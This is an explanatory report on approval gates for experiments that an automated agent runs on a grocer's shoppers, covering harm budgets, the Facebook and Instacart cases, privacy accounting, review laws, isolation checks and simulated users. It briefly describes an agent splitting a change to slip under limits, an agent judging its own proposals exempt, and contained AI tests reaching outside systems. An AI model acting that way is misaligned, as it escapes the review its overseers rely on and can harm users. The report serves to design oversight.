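Li and his co-authors simulated 5,000 releases of a change that caused a loss of one unit per treated user, with ten stages of 500 users, a budget of 500 units and a 5% tolerance for exceeding it. For four different patterns of outcomes, between 1.2% and 1.5% of the releases exhausted the budget, well within the tolerance. In a fifth simulation, the loss per user started at zero and grew by one unit at every stage, and 18% of releases exceeded the budget because the algorithm had chosen each stage's exposure based on earlier, milder results.

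Harm that grows during a test is not unusual. Google found in experiments that people's willingness to click on ads changes over weeks of exposure, so a company would need a larger safety margin for product changes that act through users' habits. There is also little evidence from practice. Li and his colleagues compared their method with one six-stage release at LinkedIn, but privacy rules denied them access to individual records, so they simulated users from group averages. One version of their schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen.

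The loss in these experiments is a loss to the business, so if the outcome is revenue, the algorithm would favour the higher cereal price, as a simple bandit would. The central theorem allows other definitions of loss, so the grocer could instead use each shopper's overpayment or the residual harm. The method would then limit harm to shoppers, provided the grocer can measure that harm during the test.

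### A tiny effect on 689,003 people

An experiment can draw strong objections even when its estimated harm is small, as a well-known Facebook experiment shows. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a test of whether emotions spread between people who never meet in person, using 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of their friends' emotional posts from their News Feeds, the site's stream of updates. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each had a control group that lost a similar number of posts at random. Depending on the user, each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed, though it could still be found on the friend's page.

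The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users wrote. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the drop in positive words was roughly one word for every five people. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations.

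In the formula, n is large, because the two groups shown fewer emotional posts included about 310,000 people who posted during the week. The average harm h is hard to quantify but looks close to zero. The unrecoverable share isn't quite zero, because people who had seen fewer emotional posts also wrote less expressively on the following days. A gate based on the product of the three would probably have let the experiment run.

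The researchers warned against dismissing the result. They calculated that, at Facebook's size in early 2013, an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Changes in word counts are also a poor guide to how anyone felt. An average shift of a fifth of a word could reflect a trivial change in everyone or a serious change in a few people, and the published averages don't show which. The paper's only stated condition for selection is that people used Facebook in English, and it reports no separate results for people who were already depressed.

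Most of the dispute was about consent. The paper argued that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal later published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. But he was concerned that the data collection might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

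Facebook's defenders reasonably point out that the company already chose which posts people saw and constantly tested ways of choosing, so users outside this experiment hadn't agreed to their feeds any more specifically than users in it had. A company that changes its ranking for everyone without a test exposes more people and learns less. But this test withheld friends' good news partly to find out whether people would become more negative, and someone may object to that even if their mood never changed. That objection would remain if h were zero, so the proposal has to treat consent as a separate question.

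Sometimes a company can avoid the risk of an experiment on its users by observing them without changing anything. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, object that such experiments have unknown consequences for the people in them. They studied emotional contagion by observing a random sample of Twitter users for a week, and used a statistical model to allow for other explanations. Observation exposes nobody to a new risk, but it gives weaker evidence of cause, since friends may share a mood because the same event affected them both.

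### What did Instacart's price tests cost shoppers?

Outsiders can't calculate the average harm from Instacart's price tests, which became widely known in December 2025, because they don't have one of the numbers they need. Otherwise, average harm should be easier to calculate for prices, because they are already in dollars.

At a Safeway supermarket in Seattle, Groundwork Collaborative found four prices for the same box of crackers. Of the volunteers, 8% saw $3.99, another 8% saw $4.31, 22% saw $4.69 and 62% saw $4.89, for an average of about $4.73. The harm should be measured against the price that everyone would have seen without the test. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. If that was true of these crackers, the standard price was $4.89 and the test saved the average shopper $0.16. If the shop would otherwise have charged $3.99, the test raised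 the price for 92% of shoppers, and the average shopper overpaid by $0.74.

A pricing proposal should state the price that would apply without the test, so that the gate can compare each test price with it. It should also count losses separately from gains. If half of shoppers pay fifty cents more than usual and the rest pay fifty cents less, the average harm is zero even though the first group lost money.

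The report's most quoted figure, roughly $1,200 a year, is an upper estimate of what price differences might cost a household, not a measured loss. Groundwork Collaborative calculated it by applying the average difference of about 7% between baskets to the $17,424 that Instacart estimates a household of four spends on groceries in a year. The result compares a household that always gets expensive baskets with one that always gets cheap ones. Instacart says it assigned customers to test groups at random by product category and location, so a household's high and low prices could partly cancel out. One shopper with the cheapest basket, for example, had the highest price for peanut butter. How long a household stayed in the same group isn't known.

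A lower estimate of the overpayments would not have predicted the reaction. Instacart had called the price changes "negligible" in its marketing. On 16 December, Consumer Reports (2025), an American consumer organisation that worked on the investigation, sent the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a petition with 41,990 signatures asking regulators to hold Instacart to account if it had broken consumer law. Instacart ended the tests six days later. It conceded that they had left some people questioning the prices they saw, and said this was "not okay" for a company built on trust. The $60 million settlement that the FTC announced the same month does not measure the harm either, because it concerned advertisements for "free delivery".

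Adding up the harm to each person exposed doesn't capture loss of trust well. Customers who never took part in a test can stop trusting the prices once they read about it, and nobody loses trust while the test stays secret. The grocer could include this effect by estimating how many customers would leave if a newspaper described the experiment accurately. The estimate would be rough, but leaving it out would treat the loss as zero.

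As with Facebook, part of the complaint was that people did not know they were being tested. Kundu, in *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI*, reports that Senator Chuck Schumer wanted websites to show a prominent label whenever they include a user in such a test. A label would let shoppers compare prices or leave, which Instacart's customers could not do. It might also change what the test measures, since shoppers who know a price is experimental may wait for a better one.

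### What the average hides

In both the Facebook and Instacart cases, h does not show how the harm is distributed among people. The $24,320 of harm from the checkout page could mean that 121,600 people each lost twenty cents. It could also mean that 16 people each lost $1,520, perhaps because a fault repeated their orders until their accounts were empty, and everyone else lost nothing. The formula gives the same result for both, although most people would want someone to review the second test.

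An average can improve even while some people are shut out. Suppose the new checkout is slightly quicker for most shoppers but doesn't work with screen readers, the software that reads pages aloud to blind people. If 1% of shoppers use one, total purchases may well rise. Splitting the results by group reveals a complete failure quickly, since no one using a screen reader will buy anything, but it is far less useful for a subtle problem. Detecting a fall of one twentieth among screen-reader users takes 121,600 of them on the new page, which means exposing over 12 million shoppers. The grocer would do better to ask a few blind shoppers to try the page before the experiment starts.

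An experiment can also harm poorer people more without targeting them. An extra fifty cents on a box of cereal matters more to a family on a tight grocery budget than to one with money to spare. The Instacart tests don't seem to have singled out poorer shoppers, since Groundwork Collaborative found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender or income. According to Kundu's article, prices varied with the customer's profile, but the study it relies on does not support this.

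Rare severe outcomes are the hardest to detect by experiment. For example, a mistake in suggested substitutions might send a product with nuts to a shopper who has an allergy. If such errors normally affect one order in 10,000 and a new algorithm doubles the rate, a test needs about 240,000 treated orders to detect the change. By then, 24 more shoppers than usual will have received the wrong food. Even if a smaller test of 3,000 orders finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence.

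The approval gate needs an estimate of the worst plausible harm to one person as well as the average harm. The agent can't get that worst case from the test's own data, so it has to come from earlier complaints and accidents or from someone who knows the product. A pharmacist, for example, would see at once that the worst case is more serious when substituting medicines than when substituting biscuits, even if the two tests had the same average harm.

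### Many small tests

Estimates for single experiments also don't include the combined harm when an agent runs many of them. If it starts 100 tests a week and one in ten contains a fault like the one in the checkout page, each faulty test causes $2,432 of residual harm, and the total is $24,320 a week, or almost $1.3 million a year. Tests that each include a small share of shoppers can also reach nearly all of them together. If each of the 100 independently exposes 5% of shoppers, a given shopper has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one changed version.

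Adding up the harm from each experiment may understate the total. A shopper may tolerate a page that loads half a second later, but leave if three tests each add half a second. An agent could also divide one large change into ten small ones, each under the limit, without intending to avoid review. Neither method prevents this, because LinkedIn's tolerance applies to each experiment separately and Li et al.'s budget covers one release. Preventing it requires a harm budget, which is a running total across all automatically started experiments.

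Privacy offers the clearest mathematics for such a total. Differential privacy is a property of a procedure that computes results from personal records and adds random noise to them. Take two sets of records that are identical except that one includes a particular shopper and the other doesn't. The procedure satisfies the definition with privacy loss ε if, for every set S of possible results,

P(result in S with the shopper) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without the shopper)

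and the same holds with the two sets of records exchanged. When ε is small, a result is almost equally likely whether or not the shopper's record is there, so anyone who sees it learns little about that shopper. If several procedures use the same records, their losses add up: k tests with a loss of ε each have a combined loss of at most kε.

Suppose the grocer's agent publishes a noisy result from each test to a shared dashboard, with ε = 0.1. Someone reading the dashboard starts out 50% confident that a certain shopper is in the records, which might cover only customers who buy baby formula. After one result, that confidence can rise to at most 52.5%. After ten results the limit is 73%, and after fifty it is over 99%. An agent that runs a hundred tests a week could reach that point within days, although no single test would have worried a reviewer.

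These limits describe the worst case, and a real reader would usually learn much less. More refined accounting gives a lower total for many tests, but with a very small chance that the guarantee fails. The total still grows with every result. Ordinary experiments offer no such guarantee because they report exact figures. If one test reports that 1,000 shoppers spent $52,310 and another reports that 999 of them spent $52,246, anyone who knows who was left out can work out that this person spent $64.

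The grocer can therefore approve a limit on total privacy loss for each set of records and have separate software subtract each test's privacy loss from it. A budget for financial harm can reset each month, but the privacy limit for the same records can't, because people still have the earlier results.

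## Which experiments does the law already send to review?

The gate should check for legal requirements before it estimates any harm, because a company can choose its own harm budget and privacy limits but not whether the law applies. If a law requires an assessment first, the experiment has to wait for it, even if the worst possible harm is that someone loses a dollar.

Few of these laws mention A/B tests. They apply because of what the experiment does, such as using health records, deciding who gets a loan or sending orders to a stock exchange. Sometimes an outside body must approve the test before it starts. More often the company has to write its own assessment, install certain safeguards or give customers certain information.

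### Research with people

University researchers in the United States work under the Common Rule, a 1991 federal policy on research with human subjects. The Environmental Protection Agency and 14 other departments and agencies wrote it into their own regulations, according to eCFR's *§ 26.1102 Definitions*. Under the rule, an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics board of a university or hospital, reviews research before it starts. The board must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It can demand changes, refuse approval, or stop a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

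The amount of review depends largely on whether the study poses more than minimal risk. FindLaw's *§ 28.46.102 Definitions* defines risk as minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations.

Unlike residual harm, this definition doesn't account for the number of people affected. Shoppers see fifty-cent price differences every week, so the cereal test would probably pose minimal risk whether it reached ten of them or ten million. The definition also doesn't specify whose daily life counts. If it means the participants' own lives, researchers could expose people to more risk if their lives were already more dangerous.

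A study can take one of three routes:

- Exempt research escapes most of the rule. HHS's *Annotated Comparison of the Pre-2018 Common Rule with the Revised Common Rule* shows that the exemption covers studies that involve people only in listed ways, unless an agency head requires otherwise. The list includes many surveys, and brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree in advance. It also includes taste tests of wholesome food, so the grocer could let people try a cereal under this exemption but couldn't secretly vary its price.
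- Expedited review is for minimal-risk research of types that the government has listed, and for minor changes to approved studies. One experienced board member can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can turn it down.
- Full-board review covers the rest. A majority of the members must meet, with at least one non-scientist present, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

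Lo notes in *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* that boards may also waive or modify informed consent for certain minimal-risk studies. The researchers must show, among other things, that they couldn't practicably do the study otherwise and that the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Federal guidance also advises institutions not to let researchers decide that their own study is exempt. Likewise, an agent that labels its own proposals shouldn't be the one to decide that they need no approval.

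Most company experiments fall outside the Common Rule for two separate reasons. First, the rule concerns research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports, as the section headings in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) indicate. Second, the definition that McNeese State University quotes limits research to systematic investigations designed to contribute to generalized knowledge, and the grocer wants to know only whether its own shoppers like a new page. Facebook published its emotion experiment as a finding about people in general, but it had run the test privately, so the first reason still applied.

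There are exceptions. A company that joins a federally funded university study may need the board's approval. The Food and Drug Administration has its own review rules for clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. These rules can cover software that diagnoses or treats a disease. Maryland requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, regardless of funding, but a product test is covered only if it counts as research.

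### Personal data

Privacy law applies to many more product tests, because almost any comparison of users involves records about them. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The company writes the assessment itself and must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. It must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one.

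The article names three cases that always need an assessment. One is extensive, systematic profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Another is large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, or of criminal records. The last is large-scale monitoring of public places. For everything else, the EU's privacy regulators published nine criteria in 2017:

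| Criterion | Example at the grocer |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Predicting what each shopper will buy |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Refusing credit without human involvement |
| Systematic monitoring | Following shoppers' movements through a store |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Purchases that reveal an illness |
| Large-scale processing | A test on every shopper in a country |
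| Matching or combining datasets | Joining purchase records with an advertiser's data |
| Vulnerable people | Tests on children, or on the grocer's own employees |
| New uses of technology | Face recognition at the till |
| Processing that can keep people from a service or contract | A credit check before shoppers may pay later |

The regulators advise that processing usually needs an assessment if it meets two criteria, though one can be enough. A company that decides against an assessment despite meeting two should record its reasons. Changing a button's colour for everyone meets one criterion at most, while ranking products by each shopper's purchase history meets at least two (scoring and large-scale processing).

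An agent that runs a hundred tests a week doesn't need a separate assessment for each one, because Article 35 concerns types of processing and lets one assessment cover a set of similar operations with similar risks. An assessment of the grocer's ranking system could cover a hundred learning rates trained on the same logs for the same purpose. It wouldn't cover a proposal to add pharmacy purchases, because that would change the risk and the company would have to review its assessment. The gate therefore needs a machine-readable record of the data and purposes in each assessment to recognise proposals that go beyond them.

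An outside authority becomes involved only if the assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce. Article 36 then requires the company to consult the regulator before it starts the processing. The regulator has up to eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can ban the processing. This power can stop an experiment, but it depends on the company admitting that its safeguards aren't good enough.

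Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made during a test if they rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

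Approving the experiment as a whole doesn't satisfy this requirement. Suppose a manager signs off a test in which software accepts or rejects 10,000 loan applications. Each applicant still receives a solely automated decision unless a person with the authority and knowledge to reach a different result considers their application. The EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in 2023 when it held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

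Most tests of layout or search order have no such effect on anyone. Price tests are less clear, because the regulators' guidance mentions prices set from personal data that are so high they effectively bar someone from goods or services. Adding fifty cents to the price of cereal is far from that, but doubling the delivery fee for disabled customers might come close.

California's rule is narrower, with more precise triggers. Its privacy agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to businesses above certain sizes. These businesses must complete a risk assessment before starting certain activities, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information and using automated technology for a "significant decision". Training such technology on personal information can also require an assessment. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that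 were already under way when the regulations took effect.

A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare, so a test of software that rejects job applicants would count. The agency removed essential goods such as groceries from an earlier draft, so the cereal price wouldn't count even if software chose it for each shopper. Tests of lending software often fall outside the regulations because California's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law.

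The assessment must weigh the benefits against the privacy risks, and someone with authority over whether the processing goes ahead must approve it. The business later sends the agency a summary but doesn't have to wait for permission. From January 2027, the business must also notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, explain on request how the technology works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. An agent running such an experiment would have to remove from the test anyone who opts out.

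### High-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring approval for experiments. Article 60 sets conditions for testing "high-risk" AI systems on people in real-world settings before the systems are released. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding on school admissions and judging whether individuals can repay a loan, but not recommending groceries.

The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, permits a test only if it meets all the conditions. The main ones are:

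- The company submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority (the body that polices product rules), and the authority approves it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except where national law doesn't allow approval by silence.
- The company registers the test in an EU database, though tests in areas such as policing go in a section closed to the public.
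- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can extend it by six more after notifying the authority and explaining why.
- Participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without a reason and ask the company to delete their data.
- Suitably qualified people with enough training and authority oversee the test, and people who are vulnerable because of age or disability get appropriate protection.
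- The system's outputs "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

The authority can inspect the test without warning, require changes, suspend it or end it. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and fix the problem at once, or suspend or end the test. Approval by silence is a weakness, because a test can start without anyone at the authority having read the plan.

The consent rules would prevent most secret A/B tests of these systems. Under the next article, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, participants must be told the purpose of the test, its expected duration, their right to refuse and how to ask for the reversal of an output. They must also receive a copy of their dated consent. Accepting a website's general terms could hardly satisfy these requirements. As an exception, the police may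 test without consent if seeking it would prevent the test, but the test must have no negative effect on the people involved and their data must be deleted afterwards.

Consent also changes what a company can learn. The company can still assign volunteers at random and compare the two groups fairly, but the result describes only people who were willing to take part. Applicants who expect software to treat them badly may be the most likely to refuse, and the company needs their results most.

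The reversibility condition requires more than a feature flag that can turn the software off. If an employer tests software that rejects 200 applicants for a job, it must be able to set aside those rejections and consider the applicants again. It can't do this effectively once it has hired someone else, so it would have to keep the job open until a person had checked the results.

Even so, the condition covers only the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, not all their consequences. A rejected applicant may accept a worse job the next morning, and reversing the rejection a week later won't undo that. The condition also sets no fraction or threshold comparable to the unrecoverable share. A company could meet the condition while much of the harm remained, so the gate still needs its own estimate of that share.

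Article 60 applies before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service. A company that changes an already released hiring tool and compares the two versions has to check the Act's other rules, including those on substantial modifications.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus", amended the AI Act and postponed most duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation did not postpone the conditions for real-world testing, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

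The Omnibus also extended Article 60 to AI in many regulated products. For some others, including vehicles, aircraft and now machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A state that allows them must require a test plan agreed with the authority and keep most of Article 60's safeguards, including consent. It need not keep the condition that outputs can be reversed and disregarded.

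The gap between these dates weakens the testing rules for now. Under the Act's definitions, a real-world test doesn't count as putting the system into service if it meets all the conditions. A test that breaks them can count as a release, and the company would then have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems. But most of those duties don't apply to hiring or credit software until December 2027. A company that doesn't follow Article 60 today therefore seems to risk less under the Act than it will later, though privacy and discrimination law still apply.

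### Very large platforms

An experiment on a recommendation system can need an assessment because of the platform's size, even if it isn't on the high-risk list. The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms and search engines, including YouTube, that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess their systemic risks every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children or people's physical and mental well-being. A company must also assess these risks before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on them. It does these assessments itself and must reduce the risks it finds. Independent auditors check its compliance each year. No authority has to approve the new function in advance, but the Commission can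 order interim measures and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission used this duty against TikTok in 2024. The company had introduced TikTok Lite in France and Spain with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings, even though TikTok had released the programme in only those two countries. It suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the programme's risks, especially its addictive effect on children. TikTok suspended the programme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. The Commission closed the case without finding that TikTok had broken the law.

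The Act doesn't define a "critical impact" or exempt tests on a small share of users. Most changes to a learning rate or a button probably fall well short of a critical impact. A change to the reward that a recommendation model learns to maximise could qualify, since it can alter what millions of people see. A platform whose agent proposes such changes could use its yearly assessment to list the kinds of change it considers critical, and have the gate hold any proposal of those kinds.

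The European Union's 2026 amendments connect this duty to the AI Act. They make the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole enforcer of the AI Act for systems built into very large platforms. Examination of those systems starts with the platform's own risk assessment, its measures against the risks and its audits.

### Trading, credit and prices

Financial rules mostly regulate what a live system can do and leave companies to decide which tests to run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Automatic controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, appears to be a duplicate, or has a price or size that suggests a mistake. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards and review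 them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

This rule does not require a regulator to approve a new trading algorithm or a person to approve each test. Human approval would be far too slow once trading starts. Knight Capital's failure led to the first enforcement case under the rule. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not linked it to any automatic control that could stop trading. For an experiment with live orders, the gate should therefore confirm that the limits work before checking whether someone approved the code.

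US fair-lending law also takes effect mainly after the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics in both consumer and business credit, according to NCLC, a consumer-law centre. The Act doesn't require lenders to get a regulator's permission for a credit test. A lender that randomly assigns applicants to two scoring models treats them alike at that step, but one model may still approve fewer women, even if it never receives information about sex.

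Until recently, federal rules recognised that a lender could be liable for such an unintended difference, known as disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed this from 21 July 2026, taking the position that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this is the first time the bureau has taken that position in the Act's nearly 50 years. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, and most opposed it.

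The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate and no longer on encouraging messages aimed at certain groups. This lowers the legal risk, under federal law, of testing loan advertisements on selected audiences.

Lenders would still be unwise to stop comparing results by group. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in housing under a separate law in 2015. Lenders must also be able to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. An agent could break this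 rule by testing a model whose reasons nobody can extract, even if the model rejects only one applicant.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, covers prices that an algorithm sets for a consumer using personal data. The seller must show the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" near the price. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The law doesn't require anyone to review the price first, and it doesn't limit what a seller that displays the notice can charge. EU consumer law similarly requires online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price.

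New York's law may apply even to a purely random price test, because experiment software often assigns people by running their account number through a formula. The law defines personal data as data that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device, and an account number fits that description. The grocer's lawyers would have to judge whether using the number only to randomise shoppers triggers the notice.

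### Sorting common experiments

In the table, "review required" means a law requires outside approval or a written assessment before the experiment. "Review likely" means the answer depends on details that someone with legal knowledge should check. An experiment marked "no specific rule found" may still be unlawful, since general laws on deception, discrimination and contracts apply. The cereal price experiment is in this last group if the grocer sets the price at random, so a gate that stopped only experiments for which the law requires review would let it start.

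| Legal position | Experiment | Rule and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Review required | A federally funded US study of how an app affects its users | Common Rule: an IRB, unless the study is exempt |
| Review required | A trial of unreleased AI that screens job applicants in the EU | AI Act, Article 60: the market surveillance authority, whose silence may count as approval |
| Review required | Large-scale recommendations based on health data in the EU | GDPR, Article 35: the company, and the regulator if a high risk remains |
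| Review required | Software that rejects job applicants in California without human involvement | State privacy regulations: the business itself |
| Review required | A function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks at a very large platform in the EU | Digital Services Act, Article 34: the platform itself |
| Review likely | Search results ranked by each shopper's purchase history in the EU | GDPR: a new assessment, unless an existing one covers the change |
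| Review likely | Prices based on purchase history | GDPR assessment in the EU; notices to shoppers in the EU and New York |
| Review likely | A new credit-scoring model in the US | Fair-lending law: no prior approval, but lawyers should check group differences and reasons for rejection |
| Review likely | New trading code with live orders at a US broker | Rule 15c3-5: automatic limits and a yearly review, but no approval of each test |
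| No specific rule found | A new button colour or a smaller image format | None, if the test adds no new use of personal data |
| No specific rule found | A new learning rate, tested on stored logs | None beyond any existing privacy assessment, if data and purpose stay the same |
| No specific rule found | Random cereal prices in the US | None that requires review; New York's notice may depend on how the software assigns shoppers |

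## When can an internal test run without asking?

Companies usually let a test run without asking if they consider it internal, such as a new learning rate tried on stored logs. No law requires anyone to review that test, and no shopper would notice it. But "internal" describes only who runs a test and on whose machines, so an internal test may still be able to reach outside systems. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that a supposedly contained test had broken into the systems of real organisations.

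The gate should therefore start an internal test automatically only if the test is isolated, meaning that a person or program has checked that it can't reach users, outside systems, real money or restricted data.

### Six conditions and how to check them

Software can check each condition before the run. In the table, "production" means the live systems that serve customers.

| Condition | Check before the run | If the check fails |
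|---|---|---|
| No real users | Send a marked message through the test and confirm that it reaches only a dummy inbox | Treat the proposal as a live experiment |
| No route to outside systems | From inside the test environment, try to contact an outside address that the company controls | Block the run, and search earlier runs in the same environment for outside contact |
| Data cleared for the purpose | Compare the proposal with each dataset's label, which lists permitted purposes and an expiry date | Use invented records, or wait for privacy staff |
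| Disposable state | Write a marker file, destroy and rebuild the environment, then look for the file | Block the run until every test gets a fresh environment |
| No writes to production | With the test's own credentials, try to change a dummy record in the live database | Withdraw the credentials and block the run |
| Caps on computing cost and duration | Start a tiny job that tries to exceed a one-minute limit, and confirm that the scheduler ends it | Block the run; if the caps work but the plan exceeds them, ask the budget's owner |

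Most of these checks attempt the forbidden action, because a connection may be open even when it is listed as closed in a settings file. No set of checks can cover every route, so the environment should block all connections by default and allow only those on a short list.

Even a perfectly isolated test spends money on computing. Suppose each of the grocer's hundred weekly tests rents a processor for 20 hours at $3 an hour. Together they cost $6,000 a week. If a faulty script starts 500 processors on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, that one test costs $90,000. A cap of $200 per test would stop it after eight minutes. A hundred tests could still spend $20,000 a week under that cap, so the grocer also needs a weekly limit. The scheduler should count processor hours itself, since the supplier's bill may arrive too late to stop a runaway test.

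A test with a key to a paid service can also spend money. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. A runaway test with such a key could do the same.

### Stored data and simulated shoppers

Evaluating a model on stored data, as in the learning-rate test, exposes the fewest people. The logs record what customers bought, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce rare details of its training data, so the grocer has to protect the model as carefully as the logs.

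A model's score on stored data can also be misleading, because logs record only how shoppers responded to what the old ranking showed them. If the new model moves an oat cereal from page five to the top, last month's data contains little evidence of whether shoppers want it. A misleading score does no harm to shoppers as long as the live test requires separate approval.

Simulated users can respond to pages that no real shopper has seen. A company describes a shopper to a language model, shows the model one version of a page and records what it does. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) describes a system called AgentA/B that sent 1,000 of these simulated shoppers to Amazon's live website to compare two designs. The results pointed in the same direction as human behaviour, although the simulated shoppers explored the site differently.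 A simulation on a live shop isn't isolated, because simulated shoppers could place real orders or be counted as customers in the sales figures.

Persson and his co-authors, who work at Spotify, ask when a simulated A/B test gives the right answer about people. It would if the model's responses had the same distribution as human ones, but they consider that unrealistic. Their weaker requirement is a stable way of translating one into the other. Let X be what the company knows about a shopper, Y* the model's response and Y what the real shopper does. From an experiment that recorded all three, the company estimates a calibration function:

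μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*]

μ(x, y*) is the average human outcome among shoppers with characteristics x for whom the model gave the response y*. To estimate the effect of a change, the company simulates the new test and takes the average of μ(X, Y*) under the changed version minus the average under the current one. Suppose that in past tests 7% of shoppers bought something when the model predicted a 40% chance, and 10% did when it predicted a 60% chance. If a new page raises the simulated chance from 40% to 60% for everyone, the estimated effect on people is an increase of 3 percentage points.

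The method depends on two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once the company knows X and Y*, knowing which version the shopper saw doesn't improve its prediction of Y. In the cereal test, this assumption would fail if real shoppers resented the experiment and left, while simulated ones considered only the extra fifty cents. Comparability means that the calibration function is the same in the human experiment and the simulated one. A grocer that learned the function from tests of page layout has little reason to trust it for prices.

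Language models can also give different answers to the same question, and this noise shrinks the estimated effect. In the simplest linear case, the standard formula for noisy measurements gives the share of the effect that remains as

S ÷ (S + N/K)

where S is the variance of the model's average answer from one shopper to another, N is the variance of its repeated answers for the same shopper, and K is the number of answers averaged. If N is four times S, one answer per shopper recovers 20% of the effect and an average of 16 recovers 80%. At two cents an answer, simulating 10,000 shoppers then costs $3,200 instead of $200.

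Persson and colleagues tested their method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments from a media website. The model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, while a flexible calibration closed the gap. Such an error would weaken a guardrail metric. If the same ratio applied at the grocer, a change that cut orders by 1% would appear to cut them by 0.39% and pass a 0.5% limit. But headlines are very different from groceries, so each company would have to measure its own ratio.

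The wider evidence is mixed. Persson and colleagues cite some studies in which language models accurately forecast the results of social-science experiments, and others in which the models' choices in simple games were more uniform and stereotyped than people's. Uniform answers are a particular problem for an approval gate because the worst harm often falls on a few unusual people, such as the shopper with a nut allergy.

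Simulation can reasonably replace a live test when the company has human results from many similar changes and the calibrated simulation has correctly predicted some results it wasn't trained on. A test of another headline on the same readers might qualify. For a new kind of change, past data can't confirm the simulation's assumptions, and Persson and colleagues conclude that people still have to take part. These are also the cases where simulation would save the most. Simulated shoppers could find a broken button in the cereal test or help the grocer drop a weak idea, but a good simulated result shouldn't exempt the live test from approval.

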